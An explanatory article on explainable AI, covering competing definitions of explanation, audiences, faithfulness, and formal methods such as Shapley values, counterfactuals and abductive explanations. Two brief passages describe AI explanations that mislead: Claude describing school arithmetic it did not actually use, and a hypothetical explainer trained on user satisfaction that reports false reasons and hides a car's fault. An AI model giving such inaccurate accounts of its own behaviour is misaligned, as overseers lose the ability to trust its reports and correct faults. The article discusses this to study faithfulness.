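# Explanation in AI: a single definition or a list of design goals

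## What AI systems are asked to explain, and to whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour and outputs of AI systems understandable to people. These systems range from a bank's program for judging loan applications to the large language models behind chatbots. A rejected applicant may want to know why the program turned the application down. The bank's engineers, or a regulator who suspects unfair treatment, have other reasons to examine the program. XAI researchers have produced many techniques for answering these people, but they have never agreed on a definition of "explanation".

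The XAI literature often refers to the *explanandum*, the thing that needs explaining, and the *audience*, the people an explanation is for. The word "explanandum" comes from the philosophy of science. Many papers call the audience stakeholders, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) calls them explainees.

### Why a trained model is hard to account for

A model is a program that turns an input into an output using numbers learned from examples. To build a loan model, developers collect past applications and records of who repaid. Each application is a list of features, measured inputs such as income, existing debt and years in the current job. A training procedure compares the model's outputs with the recorded outcomes and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. Developers don't write a rule for how much debt is too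 much, though the finished model may behave as if it had one.

Some models remain readable after training. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a linear regression that predicts how many bicycles a hire scheme will rent out on a given day. If everything else stays the same, each extra degree Celsius adds 110.7 bicycles to the prediction, and rain, snow or storm subtracts 1,901.5 compared with good weather. Anyone with the full list of these figures can calculate a prediction by hand.

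Most current image and language systems are neural networks, and these are another matter. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has its own weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the early layers of an image model might respond to edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Training produces these intermediate patterns without anyone specifying them. (Researchers call them learned features, which are different from the input features of the loan example.)

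The owner of such a network can print out every weight, but one prediction can take millions of multiplications. Christoph Molnar writes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* that a human has no chance of following the path from input to output. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his colleague Chris Olah. More capable models have not removed the difficulty. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that every frontier lab now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing.

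Secrecy can also make a model opaque. Sokol and Flach, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, distinguish between proprietary models that their makers could explain but do not disclose and models too complex for any human to understand. They add that opacity comes in degrees and depends partly on the reader. Someone who knows how to read a decision tree, a chart of successive tests on the input, can understand a small one but not a very deep one, even though nothing in it is hidden.

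### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation is *local* if it explains a single prediction and *global* if it explains the model's behaviour in general. For a model that classifies medical images, the local question, as Gomes and colleagues phrase it, is which features of a particular image led to its classification. The global question is which features the model generally associates with images of that class.

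Explaining a single prediction can reveal a fault that affects the whole model. Gomes and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christian" and "atheism" with 92.4% accuracy on test data. An explanation of one message showed that the word "Posting" had a surprisingly large influence. Without it, the model's probability for "atheism" would fall from 0.58 to 0.43. "Posting" is part of the email header and has nothing to do with religion. It appeared in 21.6% of the training messages, but only twice in the "Christian" class, so the model had learned a quirk of the dataset that would not hold elsewhere. This problem was not visible from the accuracy figure. The explanation of one message only raised the suspicion, which a count across the whole dataset then confirmed.

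### What researchers now call explanations

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, reserves the word "explanation" for the process of explaining and calls the output the *explanans*. Most people use "explanation" for the output too. The outputs take several quite different forms.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its importance to the output. In an example that Gomes and colleagues use, a model prices a flat at €300,000, while its average prediction is €310,000. The nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the second-floor location nothing and a ban on cats −€50,000. These contributions add up to the −€10,000 difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this kind of splitting as one narrow problem within explanation and cautions against reading the scores causally. The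 −€50,000 does not mean that allowing cats would raise this flat's predicted price by €50,000.

A heatmap is usually a feature attribution for an image. Each pixel or region gets a score, and software overlays the scores on the image as colours. On an X-ray, the warm colours might cover one small area of a lung. The viewer can see where the influential pixels are, but still has to guess what about them mattered.

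Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output. A refused loan applicant might read that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been €4,000 higher. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the usual method as a search for a new input that trades off how close it is to the original against how close its output is to the desired result.

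Other methods explain a prediction by pointing to training examples. For a house-price model, the explanation can be a very similar house from the training data, with its price adjusted for differences such as an extra room. A related technique looks for the training examples that most influenced the prediction, which may not be the ones most similar to the new case.

Another way to explain a complicated model is to use a simpler stand-in, often called a surrogate. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, makes many altered copies of one input, records how the model responds to each, and fits a simple model to the responses. Gomes and colleagues demonstrate it on a spam filter with the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". In the copies listed, the predicted probability of spam was 0.99 whenever "channel!" remained and 0.17 whenever it was missing, so LIME gave "channel!" a weight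 of about 6.2 and "Christmas" and "Song" a weight of zero. The surrogate describes how the filter behaves on comments close to this one and may be badly wrong about others.

Text is the most familiar form of explanation. A self-driving car might display "slowing down because of the stop light ahead", and a language model can write out reasons for its answer.

The last kind is an account of a model's internal mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside its model Claude when a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found internal activity representing "Dallas is in Texas", which connected to activity representing "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with a California one, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used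 the intermediate step. The method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Researchers and practitioners favour different kinds of explanation. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, analysed 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% concerned human-recognisable concepts inside models, 19% concerned internal mechanisms, and 18% concerned feature attribution and heatmaps. When the same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 70.6% reported using feature attribution. The survey group was small and probably self-selected, but the gap between its use of feature attribution and the share of papers on it is wide.

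### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness*, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually does. A clear, sensible explanation can still be unfaithful. If a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the method taught in school, with a carried 1. Anthropic's researchers found that the model had used a different procedure, in which one path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two then combined. Claude's explanation was therefore unfaithful, although the method it described works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general reason to be wary of text explanations: many plausible stories can rationalise any behaviour after the fact.

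Training a model to give explanations that people find satisfying can hide faults in the system it explains. Gomes and colleagues imagine a faulty self-driving car that stops whenever it rains, and a second model that explains the car's actions. Passengers find "stopped for a red light" more satisfying than "stopped because it started to rain". If developers train the second model on passengers' reactions, it may start giving the red-light explanation when the car stops for rain, and the fault then goes unnoticed.

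A viewer also cannot judge a heatmap's faithfulness by eye. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when the highlighted region looks wrong, either the model or the explanation method could be at fault. A region that looks right can also mislead, because a faulty method can produce a sensible heatmap for a faulty model. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness usually necessary but never sufficient, since a correct explanation may still be too coarse to help anyone.

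### One cancer detector, four audiences

Gomes and colleagues illustrate the importance of the audience with an imagined model that detects cancer on X-rays and classifies its stage.

An oncologist knows what a tumour looks like on an X-ray and wants to know whether the model relies on the same signs. One suggested explanation for this audience is a short statement that a certain area looks lighter than its surroundings, which indicates denser tissue that might be cancerous.

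The engineer who maintains the model asks how it finds that area. A series of heatmaps, one for each layer of the network, would help, as would training images that the model treats as similar. The engineer might discover from these that the model has fitted its training examples too closely, or that the data are skewed.

The patient has to decide whether to believe the diagnosis. To help with this, Gomes and colleagues propose comparing X-rays labelled by human experts with X-rays labelled by the model, so that the patient can see that the results are similar, though they expect most patients to rely on their doctor's judgement anyway. The comparison is an odd sort of explanation because it gives evidence that the model tends to be right without showing how it reached this patient's result. It counts as an explanation if an explanation is whatever meets the audience's need, but only as reassurance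 if an explanation must give the reasons for an output.

A regulator deciding whether hospitals may use the model needs an explanation of the whole system, including its accuracy, its treatment of private data and its biases, rather than of one diagnosis. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the US FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts, is similarly broad. It recommends that manufacturers disclose, among other things, a device's intended use, its performance, its known failure modes and any patient groups that the data represent poorly. It also recommends disclosing the basis for the device's outputs, with the qualification that it should be available and easily understood.

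Gomes and colleagues did not test these explanations on oncologists or patients, so whether they would satisfy anyone is an open question. But the cancer example shows that audiences can differ in more than vocabulary, because the engineer and the patient are asking about different things. Sokol and Flach mention a milder case, in which staff and patients hear the same diagnosis explained, staff in terms of test results and patients in terms of symptoms they can observe.

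### Three questions that get mixed up

Arguments about explanation in AI tend to run together what an explanation is, what makes one good, and what a given system must provide.

Molnar separates the first two in an earlier chapter, *Human-friendly Explanations*, which draws on Tim Miller's survey of research. The chapter defines an explanation as the answer to a why-question. People prefer explanations that are short, name one or two causes, contrast what happened with what might have happened instead, and suit the person receiving them. Molnar finds it disturbing that truthfulness seems to matter less to people than this selectiveness. He also tells readers to ignore these preferences when the task requires it, as when the law obliges them to list every influencing feature or when they are debugging a model.

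A heatmap from the cancer detector is an explanation in Molnar's sense if it answers why the model flagged a particular X-ray. It is still a poor explanation if the highlighted pixels had little effect on the output. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap may be useless to a patient who wants to know how often the model is wrong.

The confusion is easy to make because some definitions of explanation include a standard of quality. If an explanation must produce understanding by definition, then an obscure one doesn't count as an explanation, even a bad one.

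Few researchers state which question they are answering. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the 617 papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what explainability was supposed to achieve. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

Some researchers want a single definition of explanation for every domain and audience. Gomes and colleagues think such definitions are too general to capture what each domain requires, and would instead list the goals for each audience of each application.

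## The definitions researchers have proposed and how they disagree

The study of explanation is much older than AI. Philosophers have mostly focused on causes (*GFGE*, 2026), while psychologists and social scientists have studied how people explain things to each other. XAI researchers have drawn on both traditions and added their own ideas.

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri et al., 2021) lists definitions from twelve sources. Three define only "interpretation". The other nine define "explanation", but they disagree about what kind of thing it is. Some define it as information about causes, and others as a simpler model, a set of input features, or something that makes a person understand.

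### Information about causes

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1986 that a person who explains an event tries to convey "some information about the causal history" of it. Josephson and Josephson (1996) define explanation as the "assignment of causal responsibility".

Anthropic's experiment with the capital of Texas fits this view well. The researchers changed the model's answer by replacing one internal pattern, so they could say that the pattern helped cause the original answer.

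Palacio and colleagues think a causal definition leaves out too much. An auditor might discover that a model is unfair without finding out why, and that alone could be enough to keep the model out of use. A defender of the causal view can reply that the auditor has found something that needs explaining but hasn't explained it yet. This is a fair reply, but a strict causal definition also implies that some tools specialists use don't produce explanations. Palacio and colleagues judge that neither LIME nor SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among the input features, supports causal conclusions. All 15 specialists interviewed by Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* had used LIME, SHAP or both.

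A causal definition can also be too broad. Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that a computer could print the contents of its memory at every instruction. The printout would record everything that led to the output, but nobody could use it. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) describes a general trade-off in which a full specification of the model and its training data is complete but incomprehensible, while an explanation that people can understand is only approximately correct. This claim seems too strong for small models such as the bicycle-hire regression, whose figures are both complete and easy to read.

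### A simpler model

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, call an explanation an "interpretable approximation of the original" model. Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020) call it a "local approximation of a complex model". The simple model that LIME fitted to the spam filter is an explanation in this sense.

The bicycle regression doesn't fit the definition of an explanation as a second model that approximates the first, because anyone can explain its predictions from its own figures. Counterfactual explanations don't fit either, because they state what would have changed a decision and don't approximate the model that made it.

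Researchers also question how far to trust an approximation. Sheh and Monteath say that infinitely many explanations will fit a single decision, just as infinitely many curves will fit a single point. The only way to find where an approximation differs from the original model is to try more inputs. Palacio and colleagues add that researchers have built networks that easily fool both LIME and SHAP.

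Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that any stand-in for a true black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If a stand-in used the same variables and mechanisms as the original, people could understand the original by reading the stand-in, and the original would no longer be a black box. But this argument rules out only perfect faithfulness. LIME's simple model is meant to match the original near one input, and it may do that well enough for its purpose.

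### A set of features

Montavon and colleagues (2018) define an explanation as the "collection of features of the interpretable domain" that contributed to the decision on a given example. The interpretable domain is whatever a person can make sense of, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a message. Vilone and Longo (2020) use almost the same wording.

A set of features is sometimes a sufficient explanation. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, mention a classifier that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that often appeared on them. A heatmap that highlights the watermark but not the horse immediately shows that something is wrong.

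In their next, harder example, a model classifies a photograph of a 20-year-old as "young adult", and the heatmap highlights the teeth. The model may have responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile, and the heatmap is the same in both cases.

Sheh and Monteath call the definition "unnecessarily narrow" for this reason. It covers which features a model used, but not how the model used them, which a decision tree does show, or how it came to use them. If a military robot mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will want to know what in its training led to the mistake, because this may help them predict future mistakes. Sheh and Monteath also imagine a service robot that takes the long way round a building and, when someone asks why, answers "Because Fred told me to go that way last week." Most people would accept this as an explanation, though it doesn't mention any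 feature of the robot's present surroundings.

The choice of definition can settle what looks like a technical question. Some researchers say neural networks cannot be explained, while others say they already have methods for explaining them. Sheh and Monteath think much of this dispute comes from different expectations. If a list of influential features counts as an explanation, neural networks are explainable. A researcher who also wants to know how the network used those features can accept the same experimental results and still say neural networks are not explainable.

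### Something that makes a person understand

Other definitions focus on the person who receives the explanation. Schmid and Finzel (2020) write that people explain things to each other "to make something clear". Lombrozo (2006) calls explanations "central to our sense of understanding". Dam and colleagues (2018) define explanation as how well an observer can understand the reasons behind a decision. Biran and Cotton (2017) define interpretation in nearly the same way.

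These definitions exclude the memory printout, as most people would want. They may include the X-ray comparison that Gomes and colleagues suggest for patients, if it helps them understand why they should believe the diagnosis.

Claude's account of its own arithmetic is a harder case because it is clear and familiar but unfaithful. Whether a user who reads it has understood anything depends on what counts as understanding, and Longo and colleagues report that philosophers disagree about this. The traditional view is that only true explanations provide understanding. Some philosophers think distorted or even false accounts can provide it, and others think some of the information can be false but not all of it.

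According to Sheh and Monteath, whether an explanation has to be true depends on the application. A user puzzled by a service robot may be better off with an explanation that is easy to accept than with the true one, as long as it matches what the robot does, but an accident investigator needs the true explanation.

If an explanation must produce understanding, researchers have to test it on people to know whether it does, and they rarely do so. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of 18,254 XAI papers. Only 253 mentioned user studies or similar terms, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, included an evaluation with people. The keyword search may have missed studies that used other words. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in about 11% of the conference papers they examined.

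### The definition in the XAI Handbook

Palacio and colleagues wanted to replace these competing definitions with a single one for the whole field, and their handbook is the fullest attempt to do so.

Palacio and colleagues say that the thing to be explained must be an undisputed fact, since otherwise the definition would be circular. For a neural network, such facts include its weights, how they are connected, and its error on a given input. They define an explanation as "the process of describing one or more facts". Because most of the dictionaries they consulted connect explaining with making something clear, they add that the description must help a human understand something related to those facts. If only another machine uses the description, they consider it part of a verification system rather than an explanation.

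Interpretation comes after explanation and is "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)". Suppose a method scores every pixel in a picture of a chicken for its influence on a model's output. Calculating the scores and drawing them as a heatmap is the explanation. Someone who says that high scores on the beak show that the model has detected the beak and associates it with chickens is interpreting that explanation.

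This distinction helps two people who disagree about a heatmap work out whether they are disputing the calculation or what it means. The scores may accurately record a calculation even if the claim about the beak is wrong.

Palacio and colleagues also want the inventors of each method to state what it takes in and puts out, how it gets from one to the other, and whether the result supports a causal claim. They apply this to LIME, SHAP and MDNet, a network that writes diagnoses of bladder cancer from medical images. LIME and SHAP take in the model's input and its prediction, and put out the weights of a simple linear model. MDNet's explanation starts from activity inside the network. It gives a 14-by-14 grid of weights for each word of the diagnosis, showing which parts of the image the network was attending to. This makes MDNet's explanation easier to trace back to the model than the other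 two. None of the three supports a causal claim, and researchers dispute whether attention weights like these show what influenced an output.

### Why Palacio and colleagues want common terms

One of their reasons is that if two methods explain in different senses of the word, they are solving different problems, so no test can show which is better.

Palacio and colleagues also think the "right to an explanation" in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, is so ambiguous that it might be possible to get around it entirely. They expect an agreed definition would help the EU improve its rules.

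They also point to research on adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image that are too small for people to notice but make a model give a wrong answer. Many researchers proposed defences without clearly defining an attack, and each could choose what to assume the attacker knew. Others soon showed that many of these defences didn't work. Researchers now try to state explicitly how small a change must be and what the attacker has access to.

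This precedent is good evidence for stating definitions clearly, but weaker evidence for having only one. Researchers can state their assumptions about the attacker for each defence without all making the same ones. XAI researchers could likewise define "explanation" in each paper without all using the same definition.

### What the handbook leaves open

Palacio and colleagues criticise other definitions for relying on terms such as "understanding" without defining them. Their own definition also relies on "understanding", which they don't define beyond suggesting that only humans understand.

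They are also unclear about whose understanding matters. In one passage, an interpretation should be no more complex than the person receiving it can follow. In another, fitting it to what that person already knows is "desirable but not indispensable". A heatmap that a patient cannot read is a poor explanation by the first standard, but possibly an acceptable one by the second.

The answers to two further questions depend on the case. Palacio and colleagues mention the debate over whether a linear approximation, or even a second black box, is an appropriate way to explain a model, but their definition doesn't resolve it. They also note that adapting an explanation to one person may help that person more, but giving different explanations to two people in identical situations may be unfair.

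The definition is broad enough to include most of the others. A causal account, a simpler model and a list of features can all describe facts and help someone understand. But the people who proposed the other definitions disagreed about which descriptions are good enough to count as explanations, and the handbook gives little guidance on this.

### How much agreement there is now

Some researchers use the handbook's terms. Dembinsky and colleagues draw the same distinction between explanation and explanans, though Adriano Lucieri is an author of both works. Elsewhere the vocabulary is still unsettled. Of the 15 specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, seven used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Ten took interpretability to mean understanding a model's inner workings, which is quite different from assigning meaning to an explanation. Usage varied more among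 the academics than among the people in industry. Afroogh and colleagues supply a glossary for their own paper and say they are not proposing it for the field.

Researchers disagree about whether a common definition is worth looking for. According to Longo and colleagues, some consider the search futile or counterproductive, while others keep proposing definitions. Longo and colleagues side with the second group. They want authors at least to say what they mean by their terms, and ideally they would like the field to collect the existing usages, compare them against quality criteria and settle the definitions "once and for all".

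Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers define their aims. They searched conference abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to its answers, only 11% of the papers claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability. The share ranged from 7% at NeurIPS 2023 to 16% at ICML 2023. About 20% of the papers emphasised theory, but the theory was usually about side issues. The team repeated the exercise for two neighbouring conferences in 2025 and found such definitions in 4% of the relevant papers at ACL (language processing) and in none at CVPR (computer vision).

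These figures probably make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. The question was about mathematical definitions, so a paper with a careful definition in words, like the one in the handbook, could have counted as a "no". The researchers checked 25 answers by hand, chosen at random across all 20 questions, so few of them can have been about definitions. A paper without its own definition may also follow an earlier one. The figures are better evidence that researchers leave their aims unstated than that they disagree about them.

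The same team also surveyed practice, and 43 people responded. Nine had used only models that are readable by design, and the team left them out of the main results. Most of the other 34 worked at universities and only 17.6% in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about companies. These 34 named 40 different methods, including 16 feature attribution methods that were mentioned 24 times in total. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that this variety may reflect real differences between tasks. The respondents' difficulties are more telling, since 23.5% had not known which method to choose and 44.1% had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues connect these difficulties with missing definitions. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an explanation, or of a feature-based explanation in particular, and the inventors of a method often don't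 say what its adjustable settings mean. The team recommends that each paper state what it explains and to whom.

Counting definitions can exaggerate the disagreement. Altukhi and Pradhan (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review*, found 15 distinct definitions of XAI in 19 studies of education, but three of them are slight variations of one sentence about methods that let human experts understand the results of AI. Another, quite unlike the rest, defines XAI as a technique for analysing how an individual student learns.

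In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles with user studies of systems such as search engines and recommenders, and compared the words used in the definitions. They sorted the definitions by whether they defined "explanation", "explainability" or "XAI", then grouped the keywords by whether they concerned where an explanation is needed, why, for whom, what it contains or how it works.

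All three sets of definitions share the words "system", "decision", "model", "understand" and "user". Definitions of "explanation" focus more on content, using words such as "reason", "feature" and "justification", while definitions of "XAI" more often mention aims such as transparency and trust. "AI" is the most common keyword in the definitions of "XAI", with 45 occurrences, but is not among the keywords for "explanation". Causality is the philosophers' main concern, but the word appears only twice in the definitions.

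The shared words suggest that researchers have a similar subject in mind, but many of the definitions differ on what "understand" means. "User" is prominent partly because Zhang and colleagues only included studies with users.

### What health experts would accept

In *Explainable AI*, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) ran a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts rates a set of proposals and then rates a version revised in response to its comments. They invited 135 clinicians, AI developers and theorists of explanation. Of these, 39 took part, 18 of them in both rounds.

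In the first round, the experts rated fragments of published definitions on a scale from 1 to 7. The fragments covered what kind of thing an explanation is, what explaining aims to do, and what the explanation is for. Many experts found this part of the questionnaire incomprehensible. They objected that it wrongly assumed a single definition, when the definition depends on who needs the explanation and why.

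For the second round, Kyrimi and colleagues proposed that an explanation is "an output that assists the user to achieve his/her purpose". The user might be a doctor or a regulator, the purpose might be to find a fault or to check for bias, and the output might be a counterfactual or a list of relevant inputs. This time 69% of the participants rated the definition 5 or 6. Earlier definitions had also mentioned the audience, including those in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) and *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021).

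Several experts found the new definition too vague. One commented that it didn't distinguish an explanation from a prediction. This is a serious problem because a correct diagnosis is an output that helps a doctor achieve a purpose, so under this definition it would count as an explanation of itself.

Kyrimi and colleagues used the comments to write a final version, which describes an explanation as a tool meant to give users insight into how a model works, what it was designed for and why it produced a particular output. This answers the objection about predictions, but it is still a single definition, and they suggest that it could serve outside health care too. The panel never voted on it, and the 69% refers to the previous version. Patients were not part of the study, and none of the 17 invited regulators replied.

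The experts agreed much more about what makes an explanation good. In the second round, 97% considered it important for an explanation to suit its purpose, 94% for it to be comprehensible, and 84% for it to be faithful to the model.

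## Why different mathematical definitions give different answers

XAI already has several precise mathematical definitions, but they disagree, as the definitions in ordinary words do. Some researchers expect mathematics to do better. In *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) attribute ill-posed questions and muddled classifications of methods to the lack of formal definitions. Yet four of the existing precise definitions give different accounts of a single prediction, even when the model only adds two numbers.

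### A model that adds two numbers

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a small prediction problem called Example B. The model should predict a target Y from two features, X₁ and X₂. X₂ is independent of Y, and X₁ equals Y − X₂. X₁ is like a measurement of Y spoiled by a disturbance, and X₂ is like a separate measurement of the disturbance alone. The best linear model is f = X₁ + X₂, because adding the two features cancels the disturbance and recovers Y exactly.

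The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Let Y be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let X₂ be a whole number from −4 to 4, all equally likely. The model classifies a case as positive if f is above 0 and as negative if f is below 0. In the case to be explained, Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so X₁ = −2 and f = 1, and the model correctly classifies the case as positive.

Nothing about this model is hidden, but the role of X₂ is hard to describe. A model with only X₂ would be right half the time, no better than guessing. A model with only X₁ could be right about 61% of the time, because most values of X₁ occur equally often with Y = 1 and Y = −1. With both features, the model is always right. Statisticians call X₂ a *suppressor variable* because it carries no information about the target by itself but helps the model remove noise from another input.

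Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. Lighting can play a similar role in photographs.

The four definitions give five answers for the case above, because one of them comes in two versions.

| Definition | Answer for this case | Question it answers |
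|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, features varied independently | X₁: −2, X₂: +3 | How far did each value move the output from its average? |
| Shapley values, conditional expectations | X₁: 0.5, X₂: 0.5 | How much does knowing each value change the expected output? |
| Minimal counterfactual | Lower either feature by more than 1 | What change to the input would change the class? |
| Abductive explanation | Both features | Which values guarantee the class, whatever the others are? |
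| Statistical association property | Rules out X₂ | Which features have a relationship with the target by themselves? |

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among its players in 1953. XAI researchers treat the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. The score of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

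Here *F* is the set of all *d* features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *j*, and *v(S)* is the average output when only the values in *S* are known. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which someone could learn the values. With two features there are two orders, so the score of X₁ is the average of its effect when it is learned first and when it is learned second.

The formula doesn't specify how to treat the unknown features. One option is to vary them independently of the known ones. The average output is then 0 when nothing is known, −2 when only X₁ is known, 3 when only X₂ is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning X₁ lowers the average by 2 whether it is learned first (from 0 to −2) or second (from 3 to 1), so its score is −2. Likewise, X₂ gets a score of +3.

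The other option is to use conditional expectations, varying the unknown features only as they vary in the data given the known ones. X₁ = −2 occurs equally often with X₂ = 3, where Y is 1, and with X₂ = 1, where Y is −1, so knowing X₁ alone leaves the expected output at 0. Knowing X₂ alone also leaves it at 0. Learning the second value, whichever feature it belongs to, raises the expected output from 0 to 1, so each feature gets half the credit.

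Shapley values satisfy four axioms, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output. Symmetry means that features that contribute equally to every group get equal scores, and dummy means that a feature that never contributes gets zero. Additivity means that the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the separate scores. Both pairs of scores satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms can't be used to choose between the two answers. They determine how to calculate the scores from a given *v*, but not which *v* to use.

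According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), the inventors of SHAP proposed conditional expectations but then varied the features independently because this was easier to compute. For a similar problem with continuous noise, Wilming and colleagues calculated that both versions give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

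The scores −2 and +3 are exactly right for an engineer who wants to check the model's addition. A doctor might conclude from the +3 that a high X₂ is a sign of the disease, which is false. The scores of 0.5 could mislead the doctor in the same way, and they also don't show the engineer that X₁ lowered the sum.

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) simulate a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes, despite the doctor's instructions. In their formula, an average breakfast raises the reading by 24 and diabetes raises it by 40. Shapley values based on conditional expectations give a high carbohydrate intake a negative score, as if a big breakfast made diabetes less likely. The score is negative because the breakfast provides another reason for a high reading, even though it has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes.

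### The smallest change that alters the class

Let *a* be the case to explain, κ the class that the model assigns, and δ a measure of distance between inputs. A minimal counterfactual is

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x}\ \delta(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \kappa(x)\neq\kappa(a)$$

The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance measure δ. If δ is the number of features that change, the nearest counterfactual lowers only X₁ or only X₂, by more than 1. If δ is straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual lowers each by slightly more than 0.5.

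Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, discuss a stricter definition, based on the work of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, that includes all the closest alternatives. They tried to compute it for 3,755 predictions by tree-based models. In 428 cases the program had not finished after five minutes, and one completed case had 17,697 closest alternatives.

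Their own definition specifies the features to change, their new values, and any features that must stay as they are to guarantee the new class. It doesn't need a distance. In the adding example, lowering X₂ to 1 makes the class negative if X₁ stays at −2. Lowering X₁ to −5, its lowest possible value, makes the class negative whatever X₂ is. A person who wants the smallest change would choose the first change, and a person who isn't sure that X₂ will stay the same would choose the second.

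In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) started from a set of desirable properties and arrived at five fundamentally different types of counterfactual. Some explain single predictions, and others explain a system as a whole.

Counterfactuals are good advice for someone who can edit the model's inputs directly, but they can fail badly in the real world. Because X₁ = Y − X₂, a real drop of 2 in X₂ would raise X₁ by 2 and leave the model's output unchanged. Lowering X₁ would change the output but not Y. Haufe and colleagues compare this to treating a symptom of a genetic condition, which may change a model's prediction without affecting the condition. They call it irresponsible to use such counterfactuals as advice on how to change the target.

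### Values that guarantee the class

A set of features *A* is enough to guarantee the class of case *a* if

$$\forall x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in A}x_i=a_i\Bigr]\rightarrow \kappa(x)=\kappa(a)$$

A set of features *A* is an abductive explanation for the class of an input *a* if every possible input with the same values as *a* for those features gets the same class, and this would no longer be true if any feature were removed from *A*. A prediction can have several abductive explanations, some with more features than others.

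*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simplified set of income data. A model predicts that a married man with a high-school education, who works 40 to 45 hours a week in sales, earns at least 50,000 dollars. His education, marital status, occupation and status as a husband guarantee this prediction, so his sex and working hours make no difference to it.

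In the adding example, neither value alone guarantees the output. If X₁ stays at −2, X₂ could be −4, which makes the sum −6. If X₂ stays at 3, X₁ could be −5, which makes the sum −2. The abductive explanation therefore contains both features.

Ignatiev and colleagues describe a duality between abductive explanations and *contrastive explanations*, which are minimal sets of features that could change the class if their values were free to vary. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation, and the same is true in reverse. In the adding example, X₁ alone and X₂ alone are the contrastive explanations, so an abductive explanation has to contain both. Anyone who has all the explanations of one kind can work out all those of the other.

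Abductive explanations and counterfactuals are closely related mathematically, but they aren't interchangeable for a reader. For the tree-based models, the abductive explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues computed had 9.0 features on average, while the counterfactuals changed an average of only 2.0.

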